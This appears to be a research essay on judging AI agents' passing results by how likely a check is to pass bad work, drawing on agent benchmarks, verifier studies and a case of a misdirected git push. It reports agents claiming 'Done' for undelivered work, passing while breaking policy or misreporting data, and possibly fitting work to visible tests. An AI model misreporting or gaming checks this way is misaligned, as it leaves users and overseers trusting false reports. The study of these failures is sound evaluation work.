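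Benchmarks also often fail agents that did the work correctly. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. The broken tasks lowered one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 percentage points. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that understated one model's performance by 16% on a set of software tasks. They also found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had caused the benchmark to underestimate by nearly 50% how often leading agents could pass all five attempts at a task.

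Model judges can reject correct answers and pass wrong ones. The same judge grades all 500 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. When Zhang and colleagues gave it correct answers in different words, it rejected 47 of them. On 72 tasks, it gave different verdicts when given the same answer twice. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but on 100 tasks it failed answers that were 4% off, and on 40 it passed answers that were 6% off.

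A high α weakens the evidence from a pass more than a low β does. If the stronger check's β drops from 0.95 to 0.50, its likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 10, so a pass is still good evidence. If its α rises from 0.05 to 0.50 instead, the ratio falls to 1.9. A low β mainly weakens the evidence from a fail, which divides the odds that the task was done by 19 when β is 0.95 but only by about 2 when β is 0.50.

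Making a check stricter usually lowers both the share of bad work that passes and the share of good work that passes. The checks that Zhang and colleagues' system wrote for Terminal-Bench rejected 89% of the altered solutions that the official tests also rejected, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A pass was fairly informative, because the reference solutions were about four times as likely to pass as those altered solutions, but anyone relying on these checks would have rejected more than half of the good work.

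### Machine-checked proof

Formal proof has the lowest false pass rates. A programmer or agent states a property of a program as a theorem and writes a proof that a computer can check. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof can cover every input that the theorem mentions. A false theorem can pass only if the checker has an error or an assumption is false, so α is close to 0 for the claim that the theorem is true.

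Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

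The theorem does not cover inputs larger than that statement allows or programs that run several threads at once, and a program that never has a memory error can still calculate the wrong answer. Sion and April write that a proof can close the gap between a specification and a program, but they leave the gap between what people want and what the specification states to human judgement. A proof also relies on assumptions about the environment in which the program runs, and these may be wrong in use.

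In the lamp example, the shop could have a proof that its refund program always sends exactly the requested amount, once, to the requested account. This would rule out the double payment that the card check misses. But if the agent requested a refund to the customer's old account, the program would send the $60 there and the theorem would still hold. As evidence that the customer got her money back, the proof has a severity of 0 against that mistake. A proof that refunds always go to the card on the original payment record would rule the mistake out, provided that the record was correct.

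## What agent benchmarks report, and what severity would add

The main result of an agent benchmark is usually a pass rate, the share of runs that passed the check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself. A 65% pass rate then becomes the claim that the agent can do 65% of such tasks. The result is consistent with that claim, but it doesn't show how many runs would have passed if the claim were false.

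### Two meanings of "confirmation"

Philosophers use "confirm" to mean supporting a claim, which is weaker than the everyday sense of establishing it. In the 1940s, Carl Hempel studied when an observation confirms a general hypothesis by being an instance of it, as a black raven confirms "all ravens are black". That hypothesis is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white shoe is an instance of the second version, so it also confirms that all ravens are black. Hempel accepted this odd consequence. A severe tester would ask how the observer chose the object. Someone who picks a raven and then checks its colour might find that it's white, but someone who picks a shoe can't find a white raven, so the shoe doesn't test the hypothesis.

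For Bayesians, evidence confirms a claim if it makes the claim more probable. A pass does this whenever β is greater than α, even if the difference is tiny. The shop's error check confirms a refund in this sense, though it raises the probability only from 80% to about 84%.

A pass rate alone provides confirmation only in Hempel's sense. Each pass is an instance that fits the claim, which is the agreement that condition (S-1) requires. If the check passes good and bad work equally often, that agreement is no evidence that the work is good. Readers need both α and β to tell how far a pass raises the probability of success, and they need α to tell whether condition (S-2) holds. Reporting is confirmation-based when it presents results that agree with a claim but omits how likely those results would be if the claim were false.

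Neyman worried about the same gap in his reply to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wrote of "degrees of confirmation". Mayo and the statistician David Cox (2006) describe the reply in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*. Neyman thought it "dangerous" to call a hypothesis confirmed when a test had found no departure from it but had little chance of detecting an important one. If the test had a good chance of detecting such a departure, he considered the situation "radically different".

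### What a pass rate is good for

Pass rates are easy to calculate and compare. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces benchmarking to DARPA, the American defence research agency. AI researchers had spent years promising to solve large, vague problems, and DARPA officials could not tell whether the researchers were making progress. In the late 1980s, the agency began to set narrower problems with public training data and score the results on data the systems had not seen. Benchmarks have since guided much successful research, including work on the protein-structure models that earned their developers a Nobel Prize in 2024.

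A pass rate can also rank agents correctly when nobody knows how often the check is wrong. If an agent completes a share c of its tasks, its pass rate R is

R = cβ + (1 − c)α

If α and β are the same for every agent and β is greater than α, an agent that completes more tasks will have a higher pass rate, apart from chance. But the difference between two agents' pass rates will be smaller than the difference in how many tasks they complete. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.95, completing another 10% of tasks adds only 6.5 percentage points to the pass rate. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to pick the better of two agents.

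The ranking can be wrong if the agents fail in different ways. The shop's card check passes every correct refund but misses double payments, so its α was 0.05 for agent A and 0.50 for agent B. If A gets 80% of refunds right and B gets 70% right, B still has the higher pass rate, 85% against 81%, because the check misses more of B's mistakes.

### Correcting a pass rate

Rearranging the formula gives the share of tasks the agent completed:

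c = (R − α) ÷ (β − α)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose a benchmark reports a pass rate of 65%, with α = 0.30 and β = 0.95. The agent then completed (0.65 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30), or about 54%, of its tasks. Out of 1,000 runs, it completed the task in about 538, and 512 of those passed. Of the 462 runs in which it failed, 138 also passed, which makes 650 passes. The agent therefore completed the task in about 79% of the runs that passed.

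The result depends heavily on α. This table keeps R at 65% and β at 0.95:

| α | Tasks completed | Passes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 97% |
| 0.30 | 54% | 79% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 49% |

When α is below about 0.09, the agent completed more tasks than the check passed, because the check wrongly failed more tasks than it wrongly passed.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If α could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40, the completion rate could be anywhere from 60% down to 45%. α must also describe the failures this agent actually makes. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time and the GPT-4o agent passed 35%, so using 0.38 as α for the GPT-4o agent would give it a negative completion rate. The GPT-4o agent probably failed more often in ways the check could catch, such as changing a booking that the rules said to leave alone.

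Few benchmarks publish enough to make this correction. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, come fairly close. Their benchmark has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and saved web pages. A model judge grades 90 of them against a total of 721 criteria, and a run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. To test the judge, human annotators graded a sample of the same decisions without seeing its verdicts. They reached a usable verdict on 278:

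| | Annotators passed it | Annotators failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 186 | 12 |
| Judge failed it | 16 | 64 |

This seems to give an α of 12 ÷ 76, or 0.16, and a β of 186 ÷ 202, or 0.92. However, Koc and colleagues chose the sample partly by the judge's verdicts, and 71% of the sampled verdicts were passes. If 90% of all the judge's verdicts were passes, and annotators would have confirmed its passes and fails at the same rates as in the sample, α would be about 0.41 and β about 0.98. Estimating α and β from such a sample therefore requires knowing how common each verdict was in the full set.

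These rates also apply to single criteria, and Koc and colleagues did not compare verdicts on whole tasks. The graded tasks have eight criteria on average. If β were 0.92 for each criterion and the errors were independent, only about 52% of correct runs would pass all eight. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its runs, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. To correct ShellBench's pass rates, people would have to grade a sample of complete runs.

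### Choosing which attempts to report

The correction assumes that every run counts once. Developers sometimes run an agent several times on a task and count the task as solved if any attempt passes. If the agent never does the task and the check's errors are independent between attempts, the probability of at least one false pass in k attempts is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If a check passes incorrect work with probability α = 0.05, the chance that it passes at least one of ten independent incorrect attempts is about 40%, so the severity of the reported success falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The errors may not be independent, however. If the agent makes the same mistake every time and the check always gives the same verdict on the same work, ten attempts are no more likely to produce a false pass than one.

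Mayo and Cox call this problem a selection effect. In their example, an investigator tests 20 independent sets of data and reports only the smallest p-value, about 0.05. Even if all 20 effects are due to chance, the probability of finding at least one p-value this small is about 0.64. They argue that this weakens the particular finding as well as raising the long-run error rate, because the search was a poor way to tell a real effect from chance.

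Searching can also strengthen the evidence. Mayo and Cox contrast this example with a search through a DNA database for the source of a sample from a crime. Someone left the sample, and each person who doesn't match is almost certainly excluded, so the earlier non-matches strengthen the case against the person who finally does match. Searching the shop's records for the order that a returned lamp came from would be similar. Rerunning an agent until it passes is different, because there may be no successful attempt to find.

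A benchmark can also report the share of tasks on which an agent passed every attempt. Researchers write success in at least one of k attempts as pass@k and success in all k as pass^k. The table gives each result's severity against the possibility that the agent never does the task, again assuming independent errors.

| Result | Severity if α = 0.05 | Severity if α = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a single attempt | 0.95 | 0.70 |
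| Passed any of three | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Passed all three | over 0.999 | 0.97 |

Passing all three attempts is strong evidence that the agent can do the task, but weaker evidence that it does so reliably. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.95, an agent that completes the task on half its attempts has a 62.5% chance of passing each attempt and a 24% chance of passing all three.

On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of passing, those figures would be about 95% and 24%, so attempts at the same task tend to pass or fail together. The judge graded each run only once (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*), so it may account for some of the remaining inconsistency between attempts. When the judge repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, six received both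 a pass and a fail (EconoTimes, 2026, *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules*).

Developers can select a favorable result without rerunning anything. Koc and colleagues tested each model at three levels of reasoning effort. On the average of all three, GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra came fourth with 58.8%. At the highest level, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 66.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64.3%. Both rankings are accurate, and either is reasonable if the tester chose it in advance. Mayo and Cox compare choosing afterwards to what the Texas marksman does, which is to shoot first and then draw the target around the bullet holes.

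Some choices made after seeing the data are acceptable. A researcher may change a statistical model because the data clearly violate its assumptions. A benchmark's developers can remove a task because a website it needs has disappeared, as long as they ignore which agents passed it.

Dropping runs that crash or time out can raise the pass rate considerably. Suppose 52 of 100 runs pass, 28 fail and 20 crash or time out. The pass rate is 65% without the last 20, but 52% if they count as failures. Either rate may be appropriate, depending on whether the agent caused the crashes and timeouts. ShellBench's published data do not distinguish retries or infrastructure errors, as Koc and colleagues acknowledge, so readers can't judge which rate is appropriate.

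Kearns cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a well-known public leaderboard.

### What a pass leaves out

Even a correct pass may cover less than readers assume. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked at how agents had obtained their passes on τ-bench. They used GPT-5 as a judge to decide whether the agent:

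- followed the company's policy
- described the policy correctly
- reported data accurately
- did what it said it had done
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions

They call a pass with any violation a "corrupt success". Unlike a false success, it leaves the right end state.

| Domain and agent | Passed | Passed without a violation | Share of passes with a violation | Severity of a pass |
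|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 0.50 |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 0.53 |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 0.38 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 0.71 |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% | 0.74 |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% | 0.66 |

The last column is for the claim that the agent did the task and followed the procedure. It assumes that the benchmark's check and the judge are both correct. In retail, the claim was false for 42% of GPT-5's runs, and half of those runs still passed the benchmark's check. In airline, the same share of GPT-5's passing runs contained a violation as in retail, but severity was higher because more runs failed the task outright and the check caught them.

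Kimi and Mistral swap places in the retail ranking when violations count as failures. Reliability also looks much worse. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but on only 24% did it pass all four without a violation. The share of tasks it passed at least once fell only from 92% to 87%.

Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each agent. They reviewed only runs the judge had flagged, so they can't tell how many violations the judge missed. They also count every violation equally, whether the agent misdescribed a rule or took a forbidden action. A customer who only wants a refund sent to the right card may not care about some of these violations, but a company that is responsible for its agent's statements probably will.

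*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher rate on τ²-bench, where 48 of 58 runs with full marks broke at least one procedural rule. All 58 came from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

ShellBench includes safety in its pass rate, with criteria such as keeping private information out of an email. Of the 40,871 runs that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 (11.2%) failed a safety criterion. An earlier version of the study, with fewer models, found 2,589 such failures among 26,151 correct runs (9.9%). If ShellBench had checked only correctness, its passes would have had a severity of about 0.91 for the claim that a run was both correct and safe.

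That figure is high because most unsuitable runs also contained ordinary mistakes. On Meng's *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), frontier agents completed 95% of coding tasks, but only 37% without causing a particular kind of harm, such as deleting unrelated files. A check of completion alone would have a severity of about 0.08 for the claim that the agent finished safely. Meng altered the tasks to provoke harm, so agents probably cause it much less often in ordinary work. On both benchmarks, a check of correctness alone has a severity of 0 against work that is correct but unsafe.

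An agent can fail a safety criterion without doing anything dangerous. In one ShellBench task, 646 of 846 runs failed because the agent's plan did not account for picking a child up from school. Some reported violations may also be grading errors. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists incorrect charges and refunds as the most common violations, but safety scores almost always improve when it excludes tasks with known grading errors.

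Adding criteria to a benchmark can make its pass rate less useful for answering a simpler question. In ShellBench's restaurant task, agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, but only 220 runs passed. Another 518 failed only because the agent had not named the files that supported its choice. For someone who just wants a suitable restaurant, β (the share of runs with the right restaurant that passed) is about 0.27, and a failed run is very little evidence about whether the agent found one.

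### Severity and validity theory

Psychologists and education researchers use validity theory to decide what a test score supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to benchmarks. A set of scores, M, supports a conclusion, I, only together with some assumptions, A:

M and A → I

They recommend four steps:

1. State the conclusion precisely.
2. List the assumptions it needs.
3. Gather evidence for and against each assumption.
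4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

We can conclude that a system will do equally well on new cases of the same kind if we assume that the test data are independent of the system, are independent samples from one population, and are numerous enough for a reasonable estimate.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write mainly about benchmarks in which a program compares a prediction with a known answer. Agent benchmarks also require assuming that the check is right. Running more tasks brings the measured pass rate closer to the long-run pass rate, but not to the completion rate.

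The two approaches complement each other. Validity theory deals with conclusions beyond the benchmark, such as whether success on ShellBench's 100 tasks indicates skill at office work in general. Planted failures can't show this, because they test the check, not the choice of tasks. Severity helps most with the third step, since evidence for an assumption can itself be weak. An expert review supports the assumption that a check is sound only to the extent that the reviewers would probably have found any defects. Experts had helped validate ScienceAgentBench before BenchGuard found 12 defects in it.

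Kearns suggests that, by the law of large numbers, combining many benchmarks should improve estimates of an ability even if each benchmark is flawed. Averaging reduces errors that vary independently across benchmarks, but it doesn't remove an error they share. If every benchmark's check passes 30% of bad work, the average pass rate will be inflated however many benchmarks it includes.

### One benchmark reported in two ways

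FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, judges whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change, which is a stricter standard than most coding benchmarks apply. Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026. The next month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison.

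*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, in which maintainers wrote the tasks and divided the criteria into those that would block a merge and those that would not. A change passes if it meets all the blocking criteria, and its score then depends on how many of the other criteria it meets. A change that doesn't pass scores zero. The average score is therefore never higher than the pass rate, and the correction for α and β applies only to the pass rate.

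Several of the criteria address weaknesses found in other benchmarks. One requires the agent's own tests to fail on the original code. Another limits which files the agent may change. The standard can also reject code that works. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed one task because its change, which printed the right warnings, relied on a detail that a later edit to the project could alter.

The task writers also tried to get deliberately wrong solutions past the criteria, and checked whether the criteria would reject valid alternatives. This is a good way to improve a check. But once a writer has revised the criteria to reject a particular wrong solution, that rejection is no longer evidence of a low α. Measuring α requires wrong solutions that were not used in the revision.

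Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. They describe it in one place as a lower false positive rate and in another as fewer misclassifications of all kinds. A relative figure is also hard to interpret without its baseline. An 81% reduction would bring α to about 0.06 if SWE-Bench Pro's α were 0.30, but to about 0.02 if it were 0.10. SWE-Bench Pro also has serious problems, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

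The table compares the published report on Claude Opus 4.8 with a fuller report on an invented agent.

| | Published report | Fuller report, with invented figures |
|---|---|---|
| Result on 100 tasks | Score of 34.3% | 200 of 500 runs passed (40%) |
| Errors in the check | 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro | 12 of 200 new wrong changes passed (α = 0.06), and 180 of 200 acceptable ones passed (β = 0.90) |
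| Attempts | Five at each reasoning level, averaged, with the best level reported | Five at a level chosen in advance, with every run counted |
| Claim | How well the agent writes code that maintainers would merge | About 40% of changes met these projects' blocking criteria, and about 91% of passes were real |

Averaging five attempts avoids reporting only the best run, but reporting the best reasoning level still favours lucky results. Suppose a model has four levels, each with a true pass rate of 50%. With 500 independent runs at each level, the highest of the four measured pass rates will be about 2 percentage points too high on average. That is more than the 1.1 points separating the top three models on ShellBench.

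In the fuller report, the corrected completion rate is the same as the pass rate because the wrong passes and wrong fails happen to cancel out. But wrong passes still matter to a maintainer deciding whether to merge a particular change, since about 18 of the 200 changes that passed would be bad. If α were 0.12 instead of 0.06, the corrected completion rate would fall only to 36%, but about 38 of the 200 would be bad.

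Measuring these rates would add little work to building a benchmark like this one. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the first version's 150 tasks, and they were already writing wrong solutions to improve the criteria. They could have set a few of those solutions aside to test the final criteria.

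## Questions to ask of a passing result

Someone deciding whether to accept an agent's work rarely has time to measure α, β and the base rate. The eight questions below cover most of what those rates depend on. They apply to a single result, unlike the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, which is for people building a benchmark.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What to conclude if there is none |
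|---|---|---|
| What exactly is claimed? | The request, and the claim restated as something a person could look up | The pass supports only what the check examined |
| Which failures would have made this check fail? | A list of likely failures, with the check's result for each | The check would miss them |
| Has anyone seen it fail on such work? | Planted failures, or real ones from earlier runs | α is unknown, however careful the check looks |
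| Who wrote it, and could the agent see it? | The history of the test files, and the trajectory | The agent may have fitted the work and the check to each other |
| Did it examine the end state or a description of it? | The record that the check read | The pass supports only the description |
| How many attempts were there, and which did the report leave out? | A log of attempts, with the planned number fixed in advance | The pass may be the best of several |
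| How often does this agent complete such tasks? | Audited results on similar tasks | Severity can't be turned into a probability of success |
| What remains untested? | The requirements, matched with the checks | Every requirement without a check is still open |

The last column follows from Mayo's weak principle. A pass is poor evidence unless someone has good reason to think a flaw would have shown up.

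### A push to the wrong repository

Yang and colleagues describe a case, r6748, to which every question on the list can be applied. An agent had to add a merge to a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch of a project's code into another. The pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request had not changed.

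The first question to ask is what the agent is claiming, because a test can be severe for one claim and useless for another. "Done" could mean that the merged code works, that the agent pushed it somewhere, or that the pull request now contains it. The user needed the last of these. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues on when anyone can check a claim about an agent at all. They require people to fix the scope, the relevant records and the decision rule beforehand. The claim is then supported, contradicted or undecidable.

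The next question, which failures would have made the tests fail, exposes the gap:

| What could go wrong | The 225 tests | A look at the pull request's latest commit |
|---|---|---|
| The merge breaks code that the tests cover | fail | pass |
| The agent never pushes the merge | pass | fail |
| The agent pushes it to the wrong repository | pass | fail |

The tests run the code but don't check the pull request, so their severity against a push to the wrong place is 0, regardless of how often agents make this mistake.

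Even excellent answers to two of the questions might not have revealed the problem. People often misjudge what a test detects, as with Django's official flush test, so it would help to know that a faulty merge had once made some of the 225 tests fail. It would also help to know that the project's maintainers wrote the tests and that the agent could not change them. Both answers would strengthen the evidence that the merged code works, but neither would show whether the agent delivered it. A report that merely mentions a check adds even less, since Luo and colleagues found that agents almost always check their own work.

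Asking about the end state shows which evidence to check. The agent had evidence of a successful push, but the user saw that the pull request still had conflicts. The agent then pushed to the branch name it expected, and the pull request still did not change. It finally found the fork, pushed the merge there, and confirmed that the pull request pointed to the right commit and could be merged cleanly. The second push illustrates a rule in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* that an attempt at recovery is not evidence of completion, so the verifier must examine the state again. Zhang and colleagues similarly instruct their check-writing system that if a comparison of states can settle a requirement, that comparison must decide the verdict, and nothing in the conversation may overturn it.

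Looking at the end state also improves agents' reports. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, doing so reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 over 144 matched pairs of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.38. A GPT model did not improve because it already reported cautiously.

Agents may often work in the wrong place. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, rechecked ten fixes that an agent had announced on a platform they help run, and four failed because the code was not where the agent had said. Two of the four were in a different file and one was in a different directory. Lei and Lei could not reproduce the fourth failure, so their own check may have been wrong.

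The number of attempts matters for the 225 tests if some of them pass and fail unpredictably, because the agent could have rerun them until they all passed. It matters less for the pull request, which either contains the merge or doesn't, even though the agent pushed at least three times. A complete count can be hard to get, since a log written only by the agent could leave out some attempts. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) requires a list of the planned runs, fixed before anyone sees the results.

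The agent's record on earlier tasks could make its report of "Done" probable without testing whether it finished this one. Even then, the record would have to come from similar work, because an agent that nearly always delivers to branches in the main repository may still do badly with forks.

Delivery was the most important thing left untested when the agent first reported. Even after the final push, the user might want to check code that the 225 tests do not cover and the unrequested branch in the main repository. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report state the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever is still unverified. Here, the agent could have reported that the merge had passed 225 tests, that it had pushed the merge to a new branch in the main repository, and that it had not looked at the pull request. The user could then have spotted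 the mistake at once.

### Two systems that tie verdicts to evidence

Two systems from October 2026 automate several of these checks. In *AgentEval*, Gao (2026) starts with the example of a refund agent that reports success, and asks whether the money moved exactly once and whether the agent changed only the authorised order. AgentEval sets such requirements before the run. It then records the initial state, the final state and the events between them, and hides the evaluator's evidence from the agent.

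The verdict can be "unknown" as well as pass or fail. Of 30 completed runs in simulated business systems, 23 passed, 2 failed and 5 were unknown. In those five, the agent asked a necessary question and received no trusted answer. Checking only whether the agent reached the goal would have counted all five as failures. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026) also leaves a claim unresolved when evidence is missing, for example when a payment is still pending.

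AgentEval also tests whether an old verdict still applies. Gao altered the evidence or its links to the test in 48 copies of earlier records. A check that only confirmed the files were intact accepted 36 of them, although they no longer matched the specification, the settings or the version of the checking software. AgentEval rejected all 48. A check like AgentEval's would help when an agent cites a healthy result from an earlier version of a service.

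*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, which grades open-ended work against a list of criteria. One model searches the end state and the trajectory for evidence and proposes claims. A separate verifier compares each claim with its original source. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and keeps a receipt that lists those claims. For example, Sauron can compare the total in a saved spending report with the account data the agent retrieved.

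To measure errors, Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of runs, each with a clean run and a run containing one of 13 kinds of planted failure. The table converts their results for Sauron and several other systems into the terms used here.

| Verifier | α | β | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.03 | 0.98 | 33 | $0.21 |
| Autorubric, given the trajectory | 0.16 | 0.87 | 5.4 | $0.26 |
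| Gandalf, given the trajectory | 0.26 | 0.93 | 3.6 | $0.99 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.22 | 0.58 | 2.6 | $0.07 |
| Archipelago | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.2 | $0.24 |
| Autorubric, given only the agent's response | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.7 | $0.02 |

A pass from the last verifier is slightly worse than no evidence, because runs with planted failures passed more often than clean ones.

AgentEval's main advantages are that it separates missing evidence from failure and detects outdated verdicts. Sauron, by contrast, marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget before deciding. But Sauron can handle work that is hard to reduce to fixed rules, and there is much better evidence that its false pass rate is low. AgentEval agreed with an independent checker on all 30 completed runs, but only two of those were failures, too few to show how often it would pass bad work.

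Neither system supplies a base rate, and both depend on someone stating the right requirements. On a separate set of 2,586 criteria, Sauron's judgments differed from those of human graders 65 times, and 62 of those differences were about how to read the criterion. In r6748, either system could have caught the mistake if its requirements had included "the pull request contains the merge", but could have accepted the work if the only requirement had been "the tests pass".

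### How severe is severe enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how sure we must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953), he says we need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An evaluator can report the severity of a pass without knowing the consequences of a mistake, but deciding whether it is severe enough requires considering them.

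Suppose that, after a pass, the task is undone with probability q. A further check would catch the failure with probability d, which would avoid a loss of L, and the check costs C. Without it, the expected loss is qL. With it, the expected loss is q(1 − d)L, plus the cost of the check. The further check is therefore worth making when

q × d × L > C

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives a similar rule for agents that pass work to one another. This rule also multiplies the benefit by the probability that the next agent doesn't introduce a new error, because catching an old error doesn't help if the next agent adds another. Anand and Singh tested the model only in simulations.

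The catch rate, d, must apply to failures that passed the first check. Rerunning the same 225 tests would have had a d of 0 against the misdirected push, so it would not have been worth paying for. False alarms also add to the cost. Kohn's (2009) teaching note, *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, includes them in the equivalent calculation for medical tests, where a false alarm leads to unnecessary treatment.

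In the refund example, the error check passed 91 refunds, but 15 of them had gone to the wrong account. Suppose each mistake costs the shop $60. The shop is considering an automated check that performs as Sauron did on planted failures, and each false alarm would take $5 of staff time to resolve. A person could then review the refunds that pass this check, at $5 each, and catch 90% of the remaining mistakes.

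| | Automated check | Human review of what passes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the refund is wrong (q) | 16.5% | 0.6% |
| Chance of catching the mistake (d) | 97% | 90% |
| Expected saving per refund | $9.59 | $0.32 |
| Cost per refund, with the automated check's false alarms | $0.29 | $5.00 |
| Worth making? | yes | no |

The human review would be worth making only if a mistake cost more than about $925.

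We can also use the rule to calculate how severe a first check must be to make the $5 review unnecessary. If a mistake costs $60, the review isn't worth making once q is below 5 ÷ (0.9 × 60), or about 9%. For an agent that gets 80% of refunds right and a first check with β = 0.95, q falls that low only if the check's severity is at least 0.61. If a mistake costs $6,000, the severity must be above 0.996. For an agent that gets 99% of refunds right, the review isn't worth making for a $60 mistake, even without a first check.

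A check that cannot change what anyone does is not worth running, even if it removes a lot of uncertainty. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits this point to a 1966 paper by Howard. In its example, an agent has a customer's address that is sixty days old. The agent can reasonably use the address to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. If the stakes are high enough and the only check is unreliable, even a pass would not justify shipping the item, so the agent should skip the check and decline to ship.

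*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one and treat without testing above the higher one. A test is useful only between the two. Similarly, an evaluator who thinks a piece of work is almost certainly bad should have it redone instead of checking it again.

### When nobody knows the possible failures

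Calculating an exact average severity requires knowing how the agent might fail, but many decisions don't need an exact average. In r6748, it was clear without estimating any rates that the tests had no severity against misdelivery.

Evaluators can also rank checks without knowing how common each failure is. In the refund example, the ledger check catches every failure the error check does, as well as payments to the wrong account and double payments, so it is at least as severe whatever mix of these failures the agent produces. A ranking based on averages is less reliable. Archipelago did poorly overall in the tests by Sanayei and colleagues, but it caught every case where the agent's action had silently failed to change the end state, with no false alarms. Evaluators mainly worried about one kind of failure should compare checks on that kind.

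Bounds can help when evidence is missing. Gao hid the evidence for 96 of 192 shopping runs, leaving 92 established successes and 4 established failures. The success rate would be 47.9% if every hidden run had failed and 97.9% if every one had succeeded. That range is wide, but it is enough to accept the result if the requirement is at least 40% and to reject it if the requirement is 99%. Small samples also give wide ranges. If we treat the ten fixes that Lei and Lei rechecked as a sample of the agent's future announcements, the share that would pass the same check could be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

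Software testers can estimate how many faults they have not yet found. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule, published by Dalal and Mallows in 1988, for deciding when to stop testing based on the rate at which new bugs appear and the cost of leaving a bug until after release. In a simulated example with 1,250 bugs, finding a bug before release saves the cost of a fifth of a day of testing. Under the rule, testing stops after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 remaining. The estimate is accurate because the simulation meets the rule's assumptions, including that bugs are found independently of one another. It would leave out any kind of bug that the tests cannot detect.

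The objection holds for failures that no check has ever detected and nobody has thought to plant. No calculation puts a limit on those, so an evaluator can only say which failures the severity figure covers.

### Whether the questions cost too much

Investigating all eight questions for every refund would stall routine work, but a shop can answer some of them once and reuse the answers until the check, the agent or the refund tool changes. These include which failures the check catches, whether anyone has seen it fail and who wrote it, since they concern the check rather than the individual result. The base rate can be reused in the same way. Each new refund then mainly requires finding the claim, the end state and the number of attempts, which a program can often look up.

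Evaluators can also put more effort into checking the claims that matter most. Yang and colleagues recommend routine checking, because in their cases the problem surfaced only when a user challenged the report, but they would concentrate on claims that determine what people merge, deploy or build on. A false belief that a security fix is in use could do far more harm than a wrong count of files. In r6748, looking at the pull request once would have taken much less effort than the investigation that followed.

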